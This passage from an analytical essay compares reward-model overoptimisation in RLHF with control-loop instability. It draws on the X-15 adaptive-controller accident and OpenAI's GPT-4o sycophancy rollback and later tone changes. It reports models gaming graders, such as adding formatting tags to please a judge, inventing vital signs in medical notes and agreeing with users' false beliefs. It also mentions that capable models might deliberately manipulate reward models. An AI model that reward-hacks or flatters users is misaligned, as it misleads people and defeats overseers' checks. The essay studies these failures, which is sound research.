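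Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that how much a penalty helps depends on the sensor, which here is the grader that scores the model's answers. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. In some runs the grader was a rule-based checker, and in others it was another small language model with access to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularisation is their own method.

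| Restraint | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

A KL penalty held the smaller model back and made almost no difference to the larger one when the checker supplied the reward, but it kept the larger model from collapsing when the judge did. Early stopping might also have prevented the collapse, because the runs without a penalty had passed their peak. But in a separate experiment on following instructions, the researchers stopped every run early, and the penalty still raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 21.7% to 27.6%. In that setting, the penalty seems to have improved how the model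 changed during training as well as limiting how far it changed.

### One rise and one fall

In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the KL from the starting model grew almost without interruption, and the proxy score climbed with it. Only the gold score reversed, and nothing in the training process depended on it. To a control engineer, these curves don't look like an unstable loop, because a loop that overshoots would turn back at some point and its sensor would register the swing. A thermostat whose thermometer reads low produces the same pattern when the gain rises, with the reading approaching the target while the room becomes too warm.

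Best-of-n gives even stronger evidence, because it involves no feedback loop. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave similar curves of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. The cause of the peak in best-of-n is therefore a good candidate for the cause in reinforcement learning too.

Gold scores can go up and down repeatedly without any feedback. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The highest proxy score never fell as the sample grew. The gold score swung because a different answer had the highest proxy score in each larger sample, and these swings disappear in the average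 over many questions.

None of the studies in this section describes a proxy score, gold score or KL that oscillates on its own. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in such runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Ackermann and colleagues show the gradient repeatedly jumping and then shrinking, but each cycle begins when the program resets the reference model.

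This is weaker evidence than a direct test would be, because Gao and colleagues report no sweep of step size or delay and mostly used default settings, which people choose partly because they are stable. One of their observations hints that speed matters. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions, and for reasons they didn't know, this appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model.

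### Retraining the reward model

If the peak comes from a faulty sensor, repairing the sensor during training should help. Iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this by retraining the reward model on judgements of the latest model's outputs.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score is

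d(a − b log d + b log k).

With k rounds, the peak would be k times as far away and k times as high. Each round would reach its own peak and add the same improvement, so four rounds would give four times the benefit of one.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and found diminishing returns. Their language model had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold reward model 7 billion. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 reinforcement learning updates. After one round, the gold score fell below zero when KL exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

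The best results came from training each reward model on all the data so far and restarting the language model from its original version. Training on all the data repairs the sensor, and restarting limits optimisation because the model never moves further from the original than one round takes it. Continuing from the previous round's model, as the formula of Gao and colleagues assumes, gave the worst results. The model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs were so uniform that a better reward model had little variety to select from. This isn't quite a fair test of the formula, because the rounds ran for a fixed length and the formula assumes that each one stops in time.

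Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round part of the way between the previous round's starting point and its result, which is a smaller correction in the loop between rounds. This gave steady improvement on average, and worked better than carrying over the whole change but worse than a full restart. It couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

A loop of this kind could in principle oscillate, like the navigation app whose predictions swing from week to week. A reward model trained only on the newest outputs might penalise the current exploit but stop penalising the previous one, which the language model could then return to. Wolf and colleagues tested training on only the newest data, with a restart each round. It did worse than keeping all the data but still improved on a single round, and they describe no alternation between good and bad rounds. However, four rounds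 could easily miss a slow cycle, and averaging over four random seeds could easily hide one that began at different times in different runs.

### Avoiding outputs where the reward is unreliable

The gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the reward, without changing the sensor or limiting distance. This pushes training towards flat maxima, where small changes in the model barely change the score. The argument is that exploits tend to lie at sharp maxima. In the runs with a language-model judge, the unrestrained model learned to add unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, which raised the judge's score without making the answers more correct. The gradient grew just as this began.

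A related method, the reference reset, periodically makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. In theory, training for i rounds has the same optimum as one round with the penalty divided by i. On a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them at any weight. The two procedures gave different results despite having the same theoretical optimum, so how a model is trained can matter as well as how far it moves from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to long training between resets, which lets the gradient shrink.

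If exploits are sharp, a larger step size might discourage them, since training at the edge of stability limits sharpness. That would reverse the engineers' trade-off, with more gain leading to less exploitation. This is a conjecture, because most of the evidence for the limit on sharpness comes from image networks trained without a reward model.

Gradient regularisation has a weakness that its inventors acknowledge. A proxy can have a maximum that is flat but wrong, and the method would then favour the error. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees low at every temperature is wrong in this way, because its readings show no sharp changes.

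Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead make training respond less strongly to differences in score. They assume that the rewards may be wrong by up to some total amount, and look for the model with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. For example, if two answers score 1.0 and 0.8 and the possible error is 0.2 or less, the model should always give the first answer. If the possible error is 0.5, it should give the first answer 70% of the time, and if it is 2, 55% of the time. In their language-model test, their method's gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the lowest possible reward, reached only 0.79. Too much caution can therefore lower the gold score more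 than overoptimisation does, at least for a developer who stops training at the peak.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Retraining a reward model after every round is expensive. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs an expert should label if the developer wants to correct the reward model just once, before the real training begins. Random outputs of the untrained model are a poor choice because they seldom include the errors that training will later amplify.

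The method, envelope sampling, starts from a model optimised against the faulty judge. This first optimisation is used only to find where the judge's errors lead. The program then samples the model's outputs, favouring rarer ones so that one common exploit doesn't crowd out the others. An expert labels this sample, the developer corrects the judge, and the original model trains against the corrected version.

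In one test, a 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary outputs, but was 2.1% after the same number on envelope samples. Collecting a label for every answer took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

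I think this is the clearest evidence in the section for the faulty-sensor explanation. The optimised model was calculated exactly, so the result did not depend on step size, delay or unfinished training. The strength of optimisation was the same in every case, and changing only the sensor removed the damage. However, the task was artificial, with just two possible answers to each question.

A second test used ordinary training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote medical notes from consultation transcripts, and the judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions and then trained the model for 128 updates.

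| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The better labels prevented the harm, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. A safe proxy isn't necessarily a useful one.

### Predicting the peak

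A developer would like to know where true quality will peak before starting to train. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of preference data. In their model, the improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons can identify only so many exceptionally good answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling.

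Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations and the useful KL budget from 8.7 to 13.3. A developer who doesn't know p can still use the growth rate, since ten times as much data adds about 2.3 to the useful KL budget.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, so stopping it at the same KL budget would probably be too soon. The formula also gives a ceiling rather than a turning point, so it can be used to predict when further optimisation has nothing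 left to gain, but not how much harm it will do.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use real human ratings. With d again the square root of the KL, they prove that a small amount of optimisation changes quality by approximately

A d + B d².

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with A in place of a and B in place of −b. A developer can calculate both coefficients beforehand from items that have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. A is √2 times the covariance of quality and proxy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B depends on the quality of items with unusually high or low proxy scores.

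The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the effect of favouring high-scoring items among the rest. At a KL of 0.1, the average prediction error was 8% of the actual improvement for human-rated summaries and 10% for translations. But a KL of 0.1 is very little optimisation, since choosing the better of two answers already gives a KL of about 0.19.

Choi and colleagues warn against extending the curve to its peak, at d = −A/(2B), and Gans's example supports the warning. By my calculation, A is 0.194 and B is −0.0082 in that example. At a KL of 0.1, the curve predicts an improvement in acceptability of 0.061, close to the true 0.059. But it puts the peak at a KL of about 139, whereas the true peak is at 0.6 and the KL can never exceed 3.9. The coefficients are calculated from averages over the starting model's outputs, which the rare exploit barely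 affects, so they can't show when the exploit will take over.

The forecast was also much less accurate for actual training. When Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the improvement was about half what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL. The average forecast error was 0.017, against an average improvement of 0.021, so the forecast was only slightly better than predicting no improvement. A second reward model, not people, measured quality in that test.

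### Gold models and people

Replacing people with a gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it probably makes the proxy look safer than it is. Both are language models with similar training, so they may share mistakes, and optimisation that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The labels can also differ from what people want, and no gold model captures that error.

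The newer experiments have the same weakness. In Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following tests, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took the place of physicians in the medical-note test. Choi and colleagues used human ratings for most of their predictions, but those tests reweighted existing texts without training a model.

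Most of the trained models were small (0.4 to 4 billion parameters), and it is unclear how the curves change with size. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the peak gets higher as either the language model or the judge grows, based on 16 combinations of sizes and training methods. The paper also fits curves against KL, but doesn't offer them as evidence because the processing of some KL values could no longer be reconstructed.

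Larger models may also fail in ways these experiments can't show. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

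## Engineering cases: machines run close to their stability limit

Control engineers have often run machines near their stability limit because a loop corrects most strongly there. They commonly found the limit by raising the gain until the loop began to oscillate, and then lowered it. This worked as long as the machine kept behaving as it had during the test.

### Governors and telephone amplifiers

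In a centrifugal governor, a steam engine spins a pair of weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Nineteenth-century engineers made governors more sensitive to hold the speed more closely, but often found that the engine sped up and slowed down in a regular cycle, which they called hunting. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for small disturbances of an engine and its governor. He showed that a disturbance is a sum of parts, each of which grows or fades, with or without oscillating. The engine runs steadily only if every part fades. For simple governors, designers could then calculate the stability limit instead of finding it by accident.

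Telephone engineers had a similar problem in the 1920s. Long lines needed many amplifiers in a row, and each one added distortion. A 3,000-mile coaxial line of 1941 needed 600 of them, according to Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier*. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs thought of building an amplifier with about 100 times more gain than necessary and feeding its output back in reverse, which would cancel most of the distortion. It was difficult to stop such an amplifier from oscillating, or "singing". The US Patent Office took more than nine years to grant the patent. It cited technical papers which held that the loop gain had to be below 1, whereas Black's was between 100 and 300. A loop gain below 1 always prevents oscillation, but the papers were wrong to treat it as necessary.

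Black's colleague Harry Nyquist was puzzled too. If the loop gain is 10, a signal of 1 comes back as −10, then as 100, then as −1,000, and the sum seems to diverge. Nyquist realised that these are the sizes the returning signals would reach eventually. At any given moment, most of them have barely started to build up, and the sum of their actual values converges. This work led to his 1932 stability criterion, which other industries were slow to adopt. Åström quotes an engineer at the Swedish company ASEA, who recalled that around 1950 he and his colleagues could tell that a design was unstable but didn't know how to fix it. Nyquist's curve showed them which frequencies mattered.

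### Tuning by oscillation

Factories had many loops to tune and seldom had equations for them. In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols, who worked for a maker of industrial instruments, published a tuning method that works without such equations. The engineer turns off the integral and derivative terms, raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily, and records the gain at that point (Kᵤ) and the period of the oscillation (Tᵤ). The engineer then uses a table to convert these values into controller settings.

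| Controller | Gain | Integral time | Derivative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 Kᵤ | – | – |
| Proportional and integral | 0.45 Kᵤ | 0.83 Tᵤ | – |
| PID | 0.6 Kᵤ | 0.5 Tᵤ | 0.125 Tᵤ |

The integral time is how long a constant error must last before the integral term contributes as much as the proportional term. The derivative time is roughly how far ahead the derivative term extrapolates the error. The integral term adds lag, so the gain has to be a little lower. The derivative term offsets some of the lag, so the gain can be higher.

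Ziegler and Nichols aimed for a response in which each swing is a quarter the size of the one before. In a loop that behaves like a damped spring, that means a damping ratio of about 0.22 and an overshoot of 50%, which most engineers now consider too much. The test can be costly or dangerous because it makes a working plant oscillate. The method also doesn't show how the limit will move later. A proportional loop set to half of Kᵤ reaches its limit if the plant becomes twice as responsive.

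### A controller that looked for its own limit

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft released from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 of the X-15-3's flights, the highest of which reached 354,200 feet. At that height, the air is so thin that moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect. With a fixed controller, the loop gain would therefore vary enormously within a 12-minute flight.

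The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of turn with the rate the pilot had asked for, and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference. A second loop, described by Thompson and Welsh in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, adjusted that loop's gain. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the tail's servos and actuators would start to oscillate. A circuit converted the size of those signals into a voltage and compared it with a fixed reference. Motors raised the gain when the voltage was below the reference and lowered it when the voltage was above.

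The MH-96 thus carried out the first half of the Ziegler–Nichols procedure throughout each flight but skipped the second half, in which the engineer cuts the gain. Its designers wanted a gain margin close to 1, far below the usual 2 to 5. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) point out in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* that the design also did not explicitly account for phase margin.

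Neural networks trained with full batches also settle near their stability limit, but their oscillations reduce the curvature of the loss, which lowers the loop gain. An aircraft's oscillations don't reduce the air density and with it the loop gain, so the X-15-3 depended on its detector to bring the gain down.

### What 65 flights showed

The controller did much of what its designers had hoped. The aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way at almost every speed and height, although the engineers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data to design the system. The controller also coped with changes to the aircraft. On some flights, an experimental coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other without affecting handling. In a simulator, pilots could fly versions of the X-15 that were impossible to control without the system.

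The MH-96's benefits were clearest above the atmosphere and on re-entry. Above the atmosphere, it could hold the aircraft's attitude automatically, which left the pilot free for other tasks. On re-entry, its high gain damped most oscillations before the aircraft reached denser air, where the fixed-gain X-15s were often still oscillating. During the powered climb and after re-entry, the aircraft handled about equally well with either system. In denser air, the MH-96 held the damping ratio at 0.5, while the fixed-gain system let it vary but kept it above 0.3, and pilots could not tell the difference. Thompson and Welsh considered the adaptive X-15 superior for flights out of the atmosphere, but concluded that adaptive systems did not substantially improve handling, even for an aircraft as extreme as the X-15.

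Finding the limit in flight was harder than the design assumed. The gain was usually above or below its critical value, for several reasons.

| Condition | What happened at the detector | Resulting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise or sharp stick movements | Extra signals arrived at the frequency it monitored | Too low |
| Play in the mechanical linkage | No oscillation appeared until a disturbance took up the slack | Too high |
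| Large commands that saturated the electronics | The saturation hid the oscillation | Too high |

Pilots usually could not feel the effect of these errors, but on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll after the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, so even a small command could saturate the system. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and pitch took up all their movement, leaving none for roll.

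Lag also caused problems. Before the MH-96 first flew, engineers discovered that the older, lower-gain system could make the tail vibrate at its structural frequency. They added a filter to block that frequency, but it delayed the correction at lower frequencies and caused oscillations there. They had to let more structural vibration through the filter and reduce the controller's maximum and minimum gains. NASA describes the result as an acceptable compromise.

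### The flight of 15 November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of the X-15-3 as the only fatal crew accident involving an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the accident's timeline to the second.

One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc electrically. The resulting noise disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. Some of it was at the frequency the MH-96's detector monitored, so the controller repeatedly cut its gain.

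A low gain would have done little harm in dense air, but the MH-96 also used its gain as a measure of how thin the air was. When the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum, the MH-96 switched on a set of small rockets to steer the aircraft where the tail could not. It switched them off when the gain fell below 60%. The noise therefore left the aircraft without automatic rocket control for most of its time above the atmosphere. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, had no indicator to warn him. By chance, the rockets came back on just before each of his planned manoeuvres, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

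Adams eventually switched to manual control of the rockets. He seems to have misread his main display, which had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off course. It was flying sideways as it came down through 240,000 feet and entered a spin. About ten seconds later, a circuit designed to detect a faulty gyroscope responded to the fast rotation by disconnecting the yaw damping.

During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the signals that would normally have lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into thickening air, which lowered the critical gain. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams then had no effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

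The limit on the surfaces' speed helped to keep the oscillation going. At their top speed of 26 degrees per second, the surfaces take about 1.5 seconds to move through 20 degrees and back. Following a smooth wave of that size and period would have required a top speed of about 41 degrees per second. A surface that can't keep up continues moving in the old direction after the command has reversed. This lag grows with the size of the command, up to a quarter of a cycle. Such saturation can therefore lower the stability limit as the swings grow, so a gain that is safe for small swings may sustain large ones.

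The flight combined a faulty measurement with a real instability. During the climb, the gain-adjusting loop worked as designed and brought its reading back towards the reference, but the reading included noise from the experiment. After the spin, the loop that moved the tail was unstable. A lower gain would have remedied this instability, but during the climb it was part of the problem.

### Whether the adaptation was to blame

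In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky put much of the blame on the controller. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and began to roll rapidly, and the adaptive gain began to cycle. A modern adaptive controller that accounted for actuator limits recovered from the same failure.

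This shows that a controller like the MH-96 can fail after a sudden change in the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the accident itself, because the other accounts describe electrical noise that lowered the gain, and none reports that a tail surface lost most of its effect. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues worked from a radio transcript and thought no flight recording was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970. Their claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes well beyond what a test on one simulated failure can support. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft might have interacted.

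The later NASA reviews place the controller in a longer chain of failures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasises faults in the electrical power, flight control and instruments, and how they influenced the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the arcing experiment, which nobody had been required to test for flight conditions. They add that ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction and could probably have saved the aircraft by ending the mission early. But they conclude that oscillations induced by the control system destroyed the aircraft, and they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

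The accounts disagree less if one treats the spin and the break-up separately. Adaptation contributed to the spin only indirectly, through the rockets, and a better display or an aborted mission might have prevented it. The break-up depended much more directly on the gain, which was far too high for the air the aircraft was entering. Adaptation alone wasn't enough to cause the break-up, though. Thompson and Welsh think that faster servos, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. But they hold that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations.

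### Adaptation within bounds

NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket for missions to the Moon, also adjusts its gain in flight, but within much tighter limits. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how engineers calculate a schedule of gains for the whole ascent in advance. The adaptive part only multiplies the scheduled gain by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor rises when the rocket follows its reference model poorly, and falls when fast oscillations appear in the commands to the engines. Otherwise it drifts back to 1.

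The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but it was chosen for thin air and was far above the critical value in denser air. The Space Launch System's gain limits change with the gain schedule. The two systems also raise the gain under different conditions. The MH-96 raised it whenever its detector registered too little oscillation, so a blocked detector had the same effect as a calm flight. The Space Launch System's controller raises it only when there is a tracking error.

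Bounds of this kind don't guarantee stability. Rocket designers normally require a loop to stay stable if its gain doubles or halves, and the adaptive factor could use up that whole margin, leaving none for errors in the model of the rocket. VanZwieten and colleagues treat the limits as the share of the margin that designers set aside for adaptation, and calculate how far the gain could vary during flight without making the nominal rocket unstable. NASA also tested the system in more than 100 simulated ascents on an F/A-18 jet programmed to respond as slowly as the rocket.

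An AI developer who finds the largest stable step size in a trial run and then trains just below it is in a similar position to the X-15's designers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the largest stable step size fell as the answers used for training got older, so a limit measured with fresh answers would be too high if answer generation later fell behind. Clipping can also make an instability harder to detect. Once it caps the updates, their size no longer grows with the error, so a monitor that tracks only update size could miss the start of the instability.

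## Production AI models: how corrections have worked and what has been proposed

Between model versions, developers fix the faults that users report. This slow feedback loop can overshoot if a correction is too strong or is based on complaints about a version they have already replaced.

Suppose a chatbot is 10 points too blunt, and each release applies a correction equal to the reported fault. If the reports concern the current version, one release fixes the problem. If they concern the version before it, the fault in successive releases is 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then 10 again. The delay alone makes the chatbot swing from too blunt to too effusive and back every six releases.

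Detecting such a swing would require measuring the same behaviour across several versions while the developer's goal stayed the same. OpenAI dates its changes to ChatGPT and usually states their purpose, so its record is a good place to start.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

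OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

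An added signal can have this effect even in a stable training run because it moves the target, just as a thermometer that reads low makes a thermostat overheat a room. Suppose that the primary signal is highest at an agreeableness of 0 and user ratings are highest at 10, and that both fall with the square of the distance from their peaks. If the ratings have weight w relative to the primary signal, training settles at an agreeableness of 10w/(1 + w), which is 0.9 at w = 0.1, 3.3 at w = 0.5 and 5 at w = 1.

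OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy, which no evaluation in the launch process tracked. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. A good result could therefore show that training had pleased users, but not that pleasing users was a good guide to quality. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

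OpenAI corrected the behaviour quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full correction about two days later.

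Other cases suggest that the delay depends on whether anyone is measuring the quantity that goes wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a version of another model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve answer length. OpenAI withdrew it in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In January 2026, a change to GPT-5.2's default thinking time accidentally lowered a separate setting, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

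A rollback can't overshoot the old behaviour, because the developer restores the old model. Training a model away from a fault is riskier, since nobody knows in advance how far its behaviour will shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a rollback, along with plans to change training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

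### Warmth from GPT-5 to GPT-6

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and drew the opposite complaint. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that people accustomed to GPT-4o found the new model cold. Just over 24 hours after announcing GPT-4o's removal, OpenAI said it would bring the model back. Later that month it made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases like "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* adds that internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

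OpenAI kept moving in this direction for five months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) called the November version of its most-used model "warmer". The December release notes, copied in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025), describe the next version as keeping the same tone. In January 2026, a new system prompt made the model more conversational.

A February update then changed direction, making GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) described the older model's tone as sometimes "cringe", because it could be overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them that they weren't broken, while GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the answer.

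Later changes were smaller. An update two weeks after the GPT-5.3 Instant release reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised shorter answers and fewer needless follow-up questions and emojis, while keeping the model's warmth. GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that month list no change to warmth or sycophancy.

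By its own account, OpenAI had a model that was too formal in August 2025 and one that was overbearing by the following winter, which is the best evidence of overshoot in the record. The quieter period since then would fit an oscillation that died out. In a smaller example from before GPT-5, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that GPT-4o would use more emojis, and two months later it reported that early testers were seeing fewer.

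These qualitative descriptions are too few to establish a pattern. From the GPT-4o update to GPT-5.3 Instant, the changes in tone went warmer, cooler, cooler, warmer, warmer, warmer, cooler and cooler, which is three reversals in seven opportunities. Eight fair coin tosses would switch between heads and tails 3.5 times on average, and three times or fewer in half of all cases. The descriptions also don't give the size of each change, so they don't show whether the swings grew or shrank.

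OpenAI publishes figures for factual errors. On questions about medicine, law and finance, it reports that GPT-5.3 Instant had a 26.8% lower rate of invented claims than earlier models when it could search the web. GPT-5.5 Instant then produced 52.5% fewer such claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about similar subjects. The tests may differ, but both corrections reduced errors. The ideal number of errors is zero, so a correction cannot overshoot it. Warmth is more likely to swing because a correction can leave a model either too warm or too cold.

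### Other explanations for the changes in tone

Some users would still complain that ChatGPT was too warm, and others that it was too cold, even if OpenAI had found the best possible tone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. If 1% found the tone too cold and 1% found it too warm, there would be 5 million dissatisfied people on each side, and any change would please one group and provoke the other. After the August 2025 update, a software developer complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers. One person's complaint is weak evidence about the average user, and a company that followed whichever side was louder could keep changing direction even if its corrections were neither delayed nor excessive.

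One response is to let users choose the model's personality. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists earlier presets such as "Cynic" and "Listener". GPT-5.1 added others, including "Friendly" and "Professional". In effect, each user gets a separate set point, which reduces the pressure on the default.

OpenAI's goals also changed. In October 2025 the company updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant, and examples of how to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. A model that became cooler after this might have been following a new set point rather than recovering from an overshoot. OpenAI didn't say in its release notes whether the new guidance led to the more measured tone of February 2026.

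Warmth and sycophancy are different quantities, since a doctor can be kind while telling a patient something unwelcome. OpenAI said that it had made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic, but the headline of Tangermann's article described the same change as "more sycophantic". Anyone with access to all the versions could test this by giving each one the same mistaken claims, counting how often it agreed, and scoring its tone separately.

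GPT-5 was a new model, not a corrected version of GPT-4o. Its coldness may have been a side effect of work against flattery, but it could equally have come from some other difference in training. It was overshoot only if the work against flattery caused the coldness, and the order of events doesn't establish that.

### Refusals

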